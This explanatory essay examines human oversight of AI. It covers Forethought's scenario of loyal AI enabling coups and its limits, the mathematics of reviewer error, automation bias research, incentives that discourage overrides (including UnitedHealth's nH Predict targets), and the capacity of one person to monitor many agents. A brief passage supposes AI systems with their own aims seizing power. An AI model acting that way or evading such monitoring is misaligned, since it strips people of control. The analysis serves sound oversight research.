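Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms, especially in armies and governments, and does not assume that AI will be obedient by default. But leaders have reasons to want loyal systems, and the authority to push for them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management persuades the company that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out legal but unethical instructions that some of the engineers might have refused.

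The report also warns that a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could then do more on their own, for example in planning or hacking, even if everyone else kept their jobs. Both dangers depend on AI far more advanced than anything that existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025. The report says many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI was plausible within five or ten years.

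One objection is that human subordinates are a weaker check than the argument suggests. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents complied with between a quarter and two-fifths of the most dishonest instructions, for a few cents. In real organisations, a boss can also choose who gets the job and punish those who refuse.

A group of people can be a strong check on wrongdoing even when each person is a weak one. Suppose a fraud needs three employees, each of whom would go along with it 40% of the time, and they decide independently. All three would agree only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Now suppose three copies of one AI model do the same work, and the model complies with 95% of such requests. The copies would probably all comply or all refuse, so the fraud would succeed close to 95% of the time. This comparison overstates how strong a check the employees are, because colleagues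 influence one another. Even so, any of the three employees might report the request, a risk the wrongdoer may not face with the copies.

A better objection is that developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders and report them. Such a system might refuse more reliably than a frightened employee because it would have no income or career to protect. Forethought accepts much of this, since it recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties into other AI systems. The disagreement is about who will control the design, because the system is a weak check on a leader who decides what it refuses. The results of Köbis and colleagues suggest that by early 2025 developers had not built in such refusals for small-scale cheating, although a die-roll game is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a coup.

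A leader who uses AI to seize power may also put themselves at risk. In an online discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that such a leader would have to trust the AI and could not easily use humans to control it. AI systems with aims of their own could then take power themselves. This doesn't make the attempt harmless, but it gives a self-interested leader a reason to keep some people around who can say no.

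A more modest version of the argument doesn't require superhuman AI, only agents good enough to close alerts for the supervisor on the hypothetical desk. Replacing the bank's six analysts with these agents would remove six people who might take a bribe but who might also report the supervisor. Whether that makes abuse more or less likely depends on who else can see the supervisor's instructions. An auditor who reads them could still catch the fraud, as could another bank that noticed the company's payments. But an analyst learns of the request before the alert is closed, while an auditor may read about it a year later, after the money is gone.

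## Why reviewers miss the errors of AI systems

An analyst who would never take a bribe can still let a launderer's payment through by mistake. Suppose the invented bank keeps its analysts but buys an AI agent that investigates each alert first and proposes to close or escalate it. The analysts then accept or reverse each proposal. The bank hopes they will catch the agent's errors, but they may also reverse correct proposals, so adding a careful reviewer doesn't guarantee better decisions.

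### How review can add errors

Let e be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the analysts catch, and f the share of correct proposals that they wrongly reverse. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then:

final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part counts the errors that get past the analysts, and the second counts the errors that the analysts create. Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time, and the analysts catch half of its errors but reverse 2% of its correct proposals:

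- errors missed: 0.02 × 0.50 = 1.00%
- errors added: 0.98 × 0.02 = 1.96%

Review has raised the error rate from 2% to about 3%. Analysts change only 2% of the correct proposals, but there are 49 correct proposals for every wrong one, so these changes add more errors than review removes. With these figures, review reduces errors only if analysts change less than about 1% of the correct proposals.

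This becomes harder as the AI improves. If the agent were wrong only 0.5% of the time, analysts who still caught half its errors would have to keep f below about 0.25% to reduce errors overall. Reducing errors was much easier before the bank bought the agent, because 96% of the raw alerts were false. Analysts who recognised 95% of the false alerts and wrongly closed a tenth of the real ones would have cut the error rate from 96% to about 5%.

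Errors are rarely all equally harmful, but the formula assumes they are. On the desk, closing a real alert lets a money launderer continue, while escalating a false one wastes time and may trouble a customer. The agent gets 208 of the month's 10,395 alerts wrong. Suppose it would close 50 real alerts and escalate 158 false ones, and that the analysts are equally good at spotting both kinds of mistake.

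| Errors per month (invented) | Agent alone | Agent with review |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts closed | 50 | 32 |
| Innocent alerts escalated | 158 | 276 |
| Errors in all | 208 | 308 |

The analysts prevent 18 real alerts from being missed but escalate 118 additional innocent ones. Before counting the analysts' wages, review is worth having only if the bank considers a missed launderer more than about 6.6 times as bad as a needless escalation.

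Review reduces errors among the agent's proposals to escalate but increases them among its proposals to close. Nearly a third of the 508 proposals to escalate are wrong, and the analysts remove 79 errors and add 7. Only about one in 200 of the 9,887 proposals to close is wrong, and the analysts correctly escalate 25 real alerts but also escalate 197 false ones. The bank may still want to catch those 25, but people are bad at finding something so rare.

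### Rare errors and fading attention

The clearest evidence about rare errors comes from medicine and doesn't involve AI mistakes. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of the images the radiologists read showed cancer. Six of the fourteen radiologists later read all 100 images in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

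The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to an expert who expected to find cancer.

People who seldom find anything become less willing to call a doubtful case positive, and they stop searching sooner. This is usually reasonable, because a doubtful sign of something very rare is probably a false alarm. Their reluctance should also lower f, and the radiologists raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), although that difference could be due to chance. Rarity therefore makes reviewers miss more but interfere less, which is a bad trade-off when a miss is the more harmful mistake.

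The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew the images were not of their own patients. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there. Other experiments cited in *The message matters* have found the same effect in people searching for a target among distractors.

Reviewers can also miss errors that are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the available checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a "silent" defect that the checks did not reveal. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

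Although two tasks in three contained a fault, the programmers fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. After 79% of the misses, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative, averaging 4.1 for the defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. A supervisor would therefore learn more by asking an analyst what they checked than whether they are sure.

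A visible failure may restore attention, but perhaps not for long. The programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This result is weak because the second group had only six people and the programmers overall did no better after a visible failure than before one. But it fits an earlier interview by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which one user of AI tools reported no longer checking after seeing the system do a good job.

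### A recommendation seen first

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias may lead people to overlook a problem because an automated system did not flag it, or to follow the system's incorrect advice. For example, an analyst might miss a shell company because the agent did not flag it, or close an alert because the agent wrongly proposed closing it.

The agent's proposal also gives the analyst a starting point, which psychologists call an anchor. The analyst reads that the payment looks normal before reading the importer's file, and may then look mainly for confirmation in the file rather than forming an opinion from it, as they would without the agent.

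*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system, which they received either before or after making their own judgement. Wrong advice affected the judgements. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports a test of a remedy in a search task. Some participants saw a computer's cues together with the mammogram, while others searched first and saw the cues afterwards. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall, without raising more false alarms.

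People who make their own judgement first are still influenced by a recommendation, though. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each employee then received either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, chosen at random. After seeing it, 81% revised their choice, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation they had received. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations.

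These people were customers rather than reviewers, and neither recommendation was an error, so they were not wrong to be influenced by the advice. But chance determined which recommendation they received. A short explanation made no detectable difference, which suggests that a bank can't assume its analysts will weigh a recommendation better if the agent gives reasons.

Advice can also help people more when it is right than when it is wrong without making them better at telling whether it is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but produced no clear gain where it was wrong. The paper interprets this gap as a sign of over-reliance, which seems too strong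 on this evidence alone, because people's accuracy didn't fall where the model was wrong.

The researchers also tried dividing questions into smaller tasks, so that people did not see the model's answers directly. Both the gap and the benefit disappeared. Where the model was right, people given the smaller tasks scored 25.1 points lower than those who saw its top two answers. Hiding a recommendation protects reviewers from bad advice but also deprives them of good advice, and they lose more when the AI is better.

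### Too many cases

Even an analyst who wants to form an independent opinion needs time to do so. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, where the creditor usually wins because the debtor has not responded. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues estimate in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) that the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case. In that time they must check more than a dozen legal requirements against about 55 pages of documents.

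The researchers trained law students to check 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The students spent about 14 minutes on each case and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct first. The audit can't show how many of these problems the attorneys would have caught in 14 minutes, but the evidence was in the papers they had. AI did not produce those papers, but the pressure on the reviewer would be the same if it had, and Worledge and colleagues expect that creditors may use AI to file even more cases.

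The volume of outputs matters because accepting one usually takes less work than correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. An analyst who agrees with the bank's agent might click once, while one who disagrees has to investigate and write down why. An analyst with five minutes for each alert may have almost no time to do that. Targets for the number of alerts closed add to the pressure to agree.

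The programmers' times suggest a similar problem. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed one. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show how much a longer review would have improved their success. When they succeeded, they also spent more of the time not using the keyboard, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that measured an analyst's effort by clicks would overlook such reading and thinking or count it as idleness.

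*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an estimate by Nasdaq Verafin, a vendor of detection software, that false alerts take up about 27% of financial crime teams' working hours. If an AI agent removed most of that work, a bank could give analysts more time for each remaining case, and d might rise. The bank could also cut staff until analysts had as little time per case as before.

### Reviewers who see only what the system saw

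More time won't help a reviewer who has no independent information. Suppose the agent proposes to close the alert on the importer's payment because the supplier's name and country look ordinary. If the bank's engineers left the trade documents out of the system, the analyst sees only the same name and country, and may read both three times without learning that the supplier is a shell company. New York Fed staff had the same difficulty with the orders that hackers sent in Bangladesh Bank's name.

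In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested people in almost exactly this position. Their 2021 experiment used a simple statistical model, so it is weak evidence of how people treat current AI, but its design shows what a reviewer without extra information can do. The 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. They saw nine facts about each student, the same facts that the model used. Before each set of five students, they chose to receive predictions from either the model or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average.

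Letting participants adjust the model's predictions made them more likely to choose it. The group that had to submit the predictions unchanged chose the model 66% of the time, and the group that could adjust them chose it about 73% of the time. A bank's analysts or customers might likewise accept an AI system more readily because a person has the last word.

Letting people adjust the predictions made them slightly less accurate. The unadjusted predictions missed the true result by 17.4 percentile points on average, and those that people could adjust missed by 18.0. Participants changed 63% of the predictions, so they were not simply accepting them. But they changed the least accurate quarter slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and by smaller amounts.

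Sele and Chugunova rightly conclude that the human monitors failed to act as an emergency brake, but it is hard to see how they could have succeeded. The model made its largest errors on students who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and monitors who had only the profiles could not recognise those students. They still made changes, which were mostly guesses and did slightly more harm than good.

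Sometimes the organisation has the missing information, but not where the reviewer can use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that monitoring suffers when relevant signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. At the bank, a complaint about the importer might be in customer-service records that the analyst cannot see, and the police request about the importer's supplier might arrive a month after the analyst closed the alert. Giving the analyst access to the complaint would probably raise d more than a warning to be vigilant would.

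### Bankers and recruiters with a fair and an unfair AI

Most of these experiments tested students, programmers or members of the public. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment on people closer to the positions at issue. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

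Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a sum-adding task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had added more sums or repaid more money. About a third decided alone, and a third had recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI, which considered both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which one they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

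The professionals followed both kinds of AI to the same limited extent. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias.

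Yet the generic AI influenced the outcome. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, said that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That conclusion is fair, but the professionals ignored much of the useful advice while absorbing some of the bias, so it does not mean that they did whatever the AI recommended.

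The study's design may have encouraged this. The professionals were paid according to the applicants' performance, so they had no financial reason to act on the warning they had received about bias. Following either AI would also have earned most of them more than using their own judgement. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right.

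Reviewers can increase errors by interfering too much as well as too little. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that efforts to prevent automation bias may make reviewers discount a system's outputs too heavily. In the formula, such training might raise both d and f. A bank that measures only how often its analysts disagree with the agent can't tell which has risen.

### When people improve the result

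People do improve decisions in some settings, although the results so far might suggest removing the reviewer. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), who share the scholar Ben Green's scepticism about oversight policies, summarise a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, with losses concentrated in decision tasks. But the combination did better than either alone where the AI did not outperform people. This fits the formula, since a weaker AI leaves the reviewer more errors to catch and fewer correct answers to spoil.

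In the opposite case, the reviewer is much weaker than the AI. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisors endorsed fraudulent investments in 13–14% of the high-risk scenarios, while the AI models almost never did. The advisors were not reviewing the models' work, but if advisors like these could cancel the models' warnings, review would probably add far more errors than it removed.

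Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that checks a debt case against the legal requirements and links each recommendation to highlighted passages in the documents. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those who didn't. They gained most on requirements that required a long search through the documents, where errors fell by up to 62%.

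The law students in this study could easily check each recommendation against evidence that the AI had not written. The programmers looking for silent defects had to invent their own tests, and the Swiss students could not check anything. The law students also had clear legal requirements to apply and more time than court staff. However, the study compared them with people working without the AI, so it shows that the AI helped them but not whether they improved on what the AI would have decided by itself.

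Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports about children to investigate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected. The staff, who judged each case as a whole, reduced the gap to 9%. The same paper describes the opposite result in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommended bail conditions more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Whether the freedom to override an algorithm makes outcomes fairer depends on how the particular people use it, so an organisation has to measure the results of overrides as well as allow them.

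Expertise and a real stake in the task also seem to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when specialists did a task from their own work. Many of the other studies used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and lose nothing if a recommendation is wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following an AI's wrong advice on easy tasks, compared with 18.2% for the general public. These results should make a bank cautious about applying the worst laboratory figures to trained analysts.

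Experts also miss errors. The radiologists who missed nearly a third of the rare cancers were specialists doing their own job. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw a wrong AI label while judging a tutoring question answered incorrectly 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. Some in both groups would have been wrong anyway, but people who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on those questions.

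The programmers' results suggest that knowing the subject helps reviewers more than knowing the AI tool. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds for anti-money-laundering analysts, those who know how launderers use shell companies will catch more of the agent's errors than those who know how to use the agent.

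But those figures measure only the errors that people caught. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help and also counted the good advice they rejected. Overall the teams did well. The AI misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right, and they missed 3.9% of the chances to let it correct them. Weak teams tended to trust the AI too much and strong teams too little, so teams of intermediate skill struck the best balance. An expert analyst may catch more of the agent's errors but also reverse more of its correct proposals, and the bank would have to count both to know whether the expert had helped.

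## How targets, pay and limited authority discourage overrides

A reviewer who finds an error still has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose the invented bank also uses AI to assess small-business loans. The system recommends refusing the importer's application, but the loan officer suspects it has mistaken a seasonal dip in sales for a sign of trouble. Overriding the refusal takes half an hour and a written justification, and puts the officer's name on the loan, so everyone can see who approved it if the importer defaults. A wrong refusal will probably go unnoticed, because the bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

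The officer may therefore let the error pass without any automation bias, having seen it perfectly well.

### When an override is worth it to the reviewer

Let p be the probability the officer assigns to the AI being wrong. Suppose the officer faces a penalty of 10 for following a wrong recommendation and 20 for a mistaken override, and that any override adds 2 for effort. These numbers are invented. The first penalty is low because such mistakes seldom come to light.

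- expected cost of following the AI: 10p
- expected cost of overriding it: 2 + 20(1 − p)

Overriding leaves the officer better off only if 10p is greater than 2 + 20(1 − p), which means p must exceed 22/30, or about 73%.

If a wrong refusal harms the importer by 100 and a mistaken override costs the bank 20, overriding is right when 100p is greater than 20(1 − p), where p is the chance that the AI is wrong. This is true when p is above about 17%, or 18% if the officer's effort is counted. An officer who thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong should clearly override it, but has a personal reason not to.

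Changing the officer's costs moves the 73% threshold by very different amounts.

| Change to the officer's costs (invented) | Overrides when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| An override takes no effort | 67% |
| A mistaken override costs 10 instead of 20 | 60% |
| Following a wrong recommendation costs 50 instead of 10 | 31% |
| Every override also costs 5 because of a target | 90% |
| Every override also costs 8 because of a target | never |

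With these figures, a simpler override form would achieve little, because effort is a small part of what an officer loses by overriding. Checking a sample of accepted refusals would do more, since it would make following a wrong recommendation riskier. A target for agreement with the AI is especially damaging because it penalises correct overrides as well as mistaken ones. If the target adds a penalty of 8 to each override, the officer's total loss from overriding is at least 10, and even an officer who is certain that the AI is wrong gains nothing by correcting it.

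The model leaves out that most people also care about the customer. If the officer gave harm to others a tenth of the weight of their own costs, their threshold for overriding would be about 57%, which is better than 73% but still far above 17%.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that a genuine override requires information, time, and authority that the system itself enforces. The loan officer could have all three and still accept the refusal. An organisation also has to make sure that people can use their authority without damaging their careers.

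### Targets for nursing-home stays

In one real case, employees in American health insurance had to weigh their judgement against a target. Medicare is the US public insurance scheme for older people and some disabled people, and private insurers run an alternative version called Medicare Advantage. Many of these insurers hire naviHealth to manage patients' care after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth's tool nH Predict compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how many days they will need in a nursing home.

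Much of the public evidence about how staff used these estimates comes from a 2023 series by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They interviewed former employees, some anonymously, and obtained internal documents. According to those documents, naviHealth set a target in 2022 for case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected, and narrowed it to less than 1% in 2023.

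The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay a total of 101. A case manager could extend one patient's stay if others left early, but the margin was small. One case manager STAT interviewed had 27 patients, including one with a projected stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same projection, the 1% allowance would be less than five days for the whole group, so a single patient who needed another week could exceed it.

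The total also included "short stays", in which patients went home early or soon returned to hospital, so a case manager's figures would presumably have looked better if a patient's health collapsed after three days.

A 1% target is too narrow to measure one person's judgement, even if the tool is right on average. Suppose actual stays vary around the projections with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure). A case manager who made every decision correctly would still exceed the target by chance about 46% of the time with 27 patients, and about 36% of the time with 300.

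A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and was not applied to an individual patient's care. If a case manager missed it, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons. The target would make more sense for the company as a whole, where chance variation would mostly cancel out. But STAT found it in a document listing one case manager's goals for 2023, and former case managers said supervisors held them to it personally.

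Amber Lynch, one of these former case managers, said the company dismissed her in 2023 for failing to meet goals that included length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so it's unclear whether she would have been dismissed for missing the length-of-stay target alone. Other former employees said managers challenged people who tried to extend stays, and questioned whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining.

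Following a wrong projection could also cause trouble for a case manager, because patients could appeal. In the loan officer's model, that should encourage overrides. According to Lynch, however, her supervisor treated a high number of appeals as a sign that she had not explained decisions well enough. She was therefore under pressure to prevent appeals rather than to correct the errors behind them.

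Several former employees thought the tool itself was useful. Some nursing homes had a history of keeping patients longer than necessary because it was profitable, and many patients would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. An insurer therefore has good reason to ask why a stay is unusually long. The objection is that the employees who must notice when an exception is needed are judged by how few exceptions they make.

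### Who could approve and who could deny

UnitedHealth's main reply is that doctors make the decisions. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that these nurses and therapists, whom it calls care coordinators, may approve care but not deny it. If they cannot establish that a stay is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, who is a physician. The company says that only medical directors issue denials, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict.

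Even if this is true, the targets could still have affected who was denied care. A coordinator who believes that a patient needs another week can approve it and go over the target, or refer the case to a doctor to decide. Pressure on the coordinator therefore changes which cases reach the doctor, although the doctor signs every denial. UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay, but make the final choice of date using their clinical judgement. So even by the company's account, the tool affects when someone considers whether the patient should leave.

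Coordinators have less authority in STAT's account than in UnitedHealth's. Former case managers said that most of their requests for extensions failed. In 2021, employees complained that doctors had ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth said that the company was not aware of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read the whole file.

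Until November 2023, naviHealth also barred its frontline staff from approving nursing-home care in advance for certain groups, including most permanent nursing-home residents. Staff had to send these requests to a doctor, and two current or former employees said the doctors usually refused them. The company replied that the cases were complex and needed a doctor's expertise, and that it did not know how often they were denied. It lifted the restrictions, saying an internal review had found that frontline staff could handle more of the cases.

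An older case casts some doubt on the claim that doctors do not rely on the tool. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. According to records STAT obtained, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate when arguing that she no longer qualified for care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, and a federal judge later ruled that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. UnitedHealth did not insure Walter and did not yet own naviHealth, so the case is weak evidence about what UnitedHealth's doctors did later.

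### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of medical professionals and disciplined employees who departed from the tool's projections. In a *Joint Status Report* (2025), they alleged that physicians also had to follow the tool. If they can prove that, the defense that doctors make the decisions would be much weaker.

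The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" also comes from the complaint. The patients infer it from their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. That reversal rate is not the tool's error rate, because it leaves out every projection that did not lead to a denial and every denial that nobody challenged, and the people who appeal may have unusually strong cases. The patients also claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the source they cite covers Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

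HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to authorise care in advance, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Successful appeals therefore amounted to about 10% of all refusals, and the figures don't show how many of the other 90% were wrong. But if patients leave most wrong refusals unchallenged, a reviewer who lets one stand has little to fear.

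No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made the coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients continue with claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The company could win on that point even if its targets discouraged staff from extending stays.

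More evidence about the targets may emerge before a trial. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. The court regarded changes in staff incentives after the company began using nH Predict as directly relevant. It refused the patients' request for the tool's source code and postponed deciding how the company used the tool.

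In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone in the same position. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Defensive reporting

Money-laundering rules can instead encourage analysts to report doubtful cases to protect themselves, a practice known as defensive reporting. An analyst who closes an alert on a real launderer may be dismissed, and the bank's compliance officers may face personal sanctions, but hardly anyone gets into trouble for reporting an innocent customer.

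Suppose that an analyst loses 100 points for closing a real alert, and that filing a report takes effort equivalent to 1 point. Filing is then worthwhile whenever the analyst believes the transaction has more than a 1% chance of being suspicious. At the present threshold, 3.8% of the hypothetical desk's alerts are real, so the analyst would do best to report every alert without opening it. Finding out that an alert is false would only save them the effort of filing, so they would not put more effort than that into looking.

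If a missed launderer does 100 units of harm to society and a needless report does 20, through wasted investigations and trouble for the customer, an analyst should report a customer only when the probability of laundering is at least about 17%, but has an incentive to report from 1%. The right threshold is the same for the loan officer, who has an incentive to wait until 73%.

Reporting every alert can lead the authorities to catch fewer criminals, even though it looks safe because no suspicious alert goes unreported. Suppose investigators have time to examine 1,000 of this bank's reports a month. If the bank files all 10,395 alerts and investigators choose among them at random, they will find about 38 real cases. If the analysts filter the alerts and file 800 reports, of which 360 are real, investigators can examine every report and find all 360. A higher penalty for missed cases cannot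 improve reporting at a bank that already reports every alert, and it gives a bank that still filters its alerts a reason to stop.

Investigators wouldn't choose at random, though. They could rank the reports with their own software, or store them until a name turns up in another case, so a report that nobody reads this month may still be useful later. But if the analyst never opened the customer's file, the report contains little beyond the bank's score, and investigators would have to do the analyst's work without the bank's knowledge of the customer.

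Penalties for missed cases do not always lead to more reports. TD Bank faced such penalties, yet kept the number of alerts low for years. A bank's analysts could easily report almost everything they see because they fear penalties, while whoever sets the alert thresholds saves money by showing them very few alerts.

An AI agent might reduce defensive reporting at first. Of the 9,887 alerts that the agent on the invented desk proposes to close, about 0.5% are real. This is below the analyst's 1% threshold, so the analyst can accept those proposals and report only the 508 alerts that it proposes to escalate. But if the penalty for a missed case rises from 100 to 250, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and the analyst has a reason to report all 9,887 as well. The threshold also falls to 0.4% if the penalty stays at 100 and the agent starts drafting the reports, reducing the effort of filing from 1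 to 0.4. In either case, the bank could send the authorities the names of thousands more innocent customers.

The bank's records would probably lead analysts to override the agent mostly by escalating alerts it had recommended closing. If an analyst closes an alert that the agent recommended escalating and the customer turns out to be a launderer, the log will contain evidence that the analyst ignored a warning, whereas escalating against the agent's recommendation will only make the analyst look careful. A supervisor might take a high number of overrides as a sign that the analysts were thinking independently, when they were mostly protecting themselves.

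The supervisor could instead check a sample of the reports for any that had no reasonable basis. If the analyst faced a penalty of 10 for each needless report, in addition to the effort of filing, the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%. A much larger penalty would make analysts reluctant to report real launderers, for the same reason the loan officer hesitates to approve the importer's loan.

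## Supervising many AI agents and keeping the skill to do it

An analyst who reports too many customers can at least look at each alert before anything happens to it. Suppose the invented bank now lets its AI agents close alerts, release or hold payments, write to customers and update records by themselves, and puts one person in charge of all the agents. That person is now closer to an observer than an approver, though with more power to step in than an observer usually has.

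The supervisor now has to review chains of actions instead of single recommendations. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them. For example, an agent investigating the importer's payment might look up the new supplier in a company register and open the record of another company with almost the same name. It could then carry out every later step correctly, find twenty years of accounts and no sanctions, and close the alert with a coherent summary. Someone who read only the summary would find nothing wrong with it.

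Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, wants people to check such processes at many points along the chain and not just at the end, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. One reason to do this is that small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets one action in 10,000 wrong and a task takes 200 actions, about 2% of its tasks contain an error.

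A supervisor also usually sees a mistake after it has taken effect, if at all, whereas an approver sees it before. Once an agent has released the £9,000, a check the next morning may only prevent a repeat. The FSB warns that some agent actions may be difficult or impossible for people to override or remedy.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Suppose the bank runs 200 agents, each taking 50 actions an hour, and the supervisor needs a minute to check each action. The numbers in this example are invented.

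- actions per hour: 200 × 50 = 10,000
- checks per hour: 60, or 0.6% of the actions
- harmful actions per hour, at one in 10,000: 1
- harmful actions caught per hour by random checks: 0.006, or one about every 167 hours

A full-time supervisor works about 150 hours a month, so they catch slightly less than one harmful action a month while about 150 take place. Even this assumes that they recognise every harmful action they see. Harmful actions are also about a hundred times rarer here than cancers were in the mammogram study. If the supervisor missed 30% of the harmful actions they saw, as the radiologists did with cancers, they would catch one about every 238 hours.

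Random checks are more useful for measuring how often the agents go wrong. If the rate of harmful actions rose tenfold, the supervisor would find about nine in a month instead of one and know that something had changed. But by then the agents would have taken about 1,500 harmful actions.

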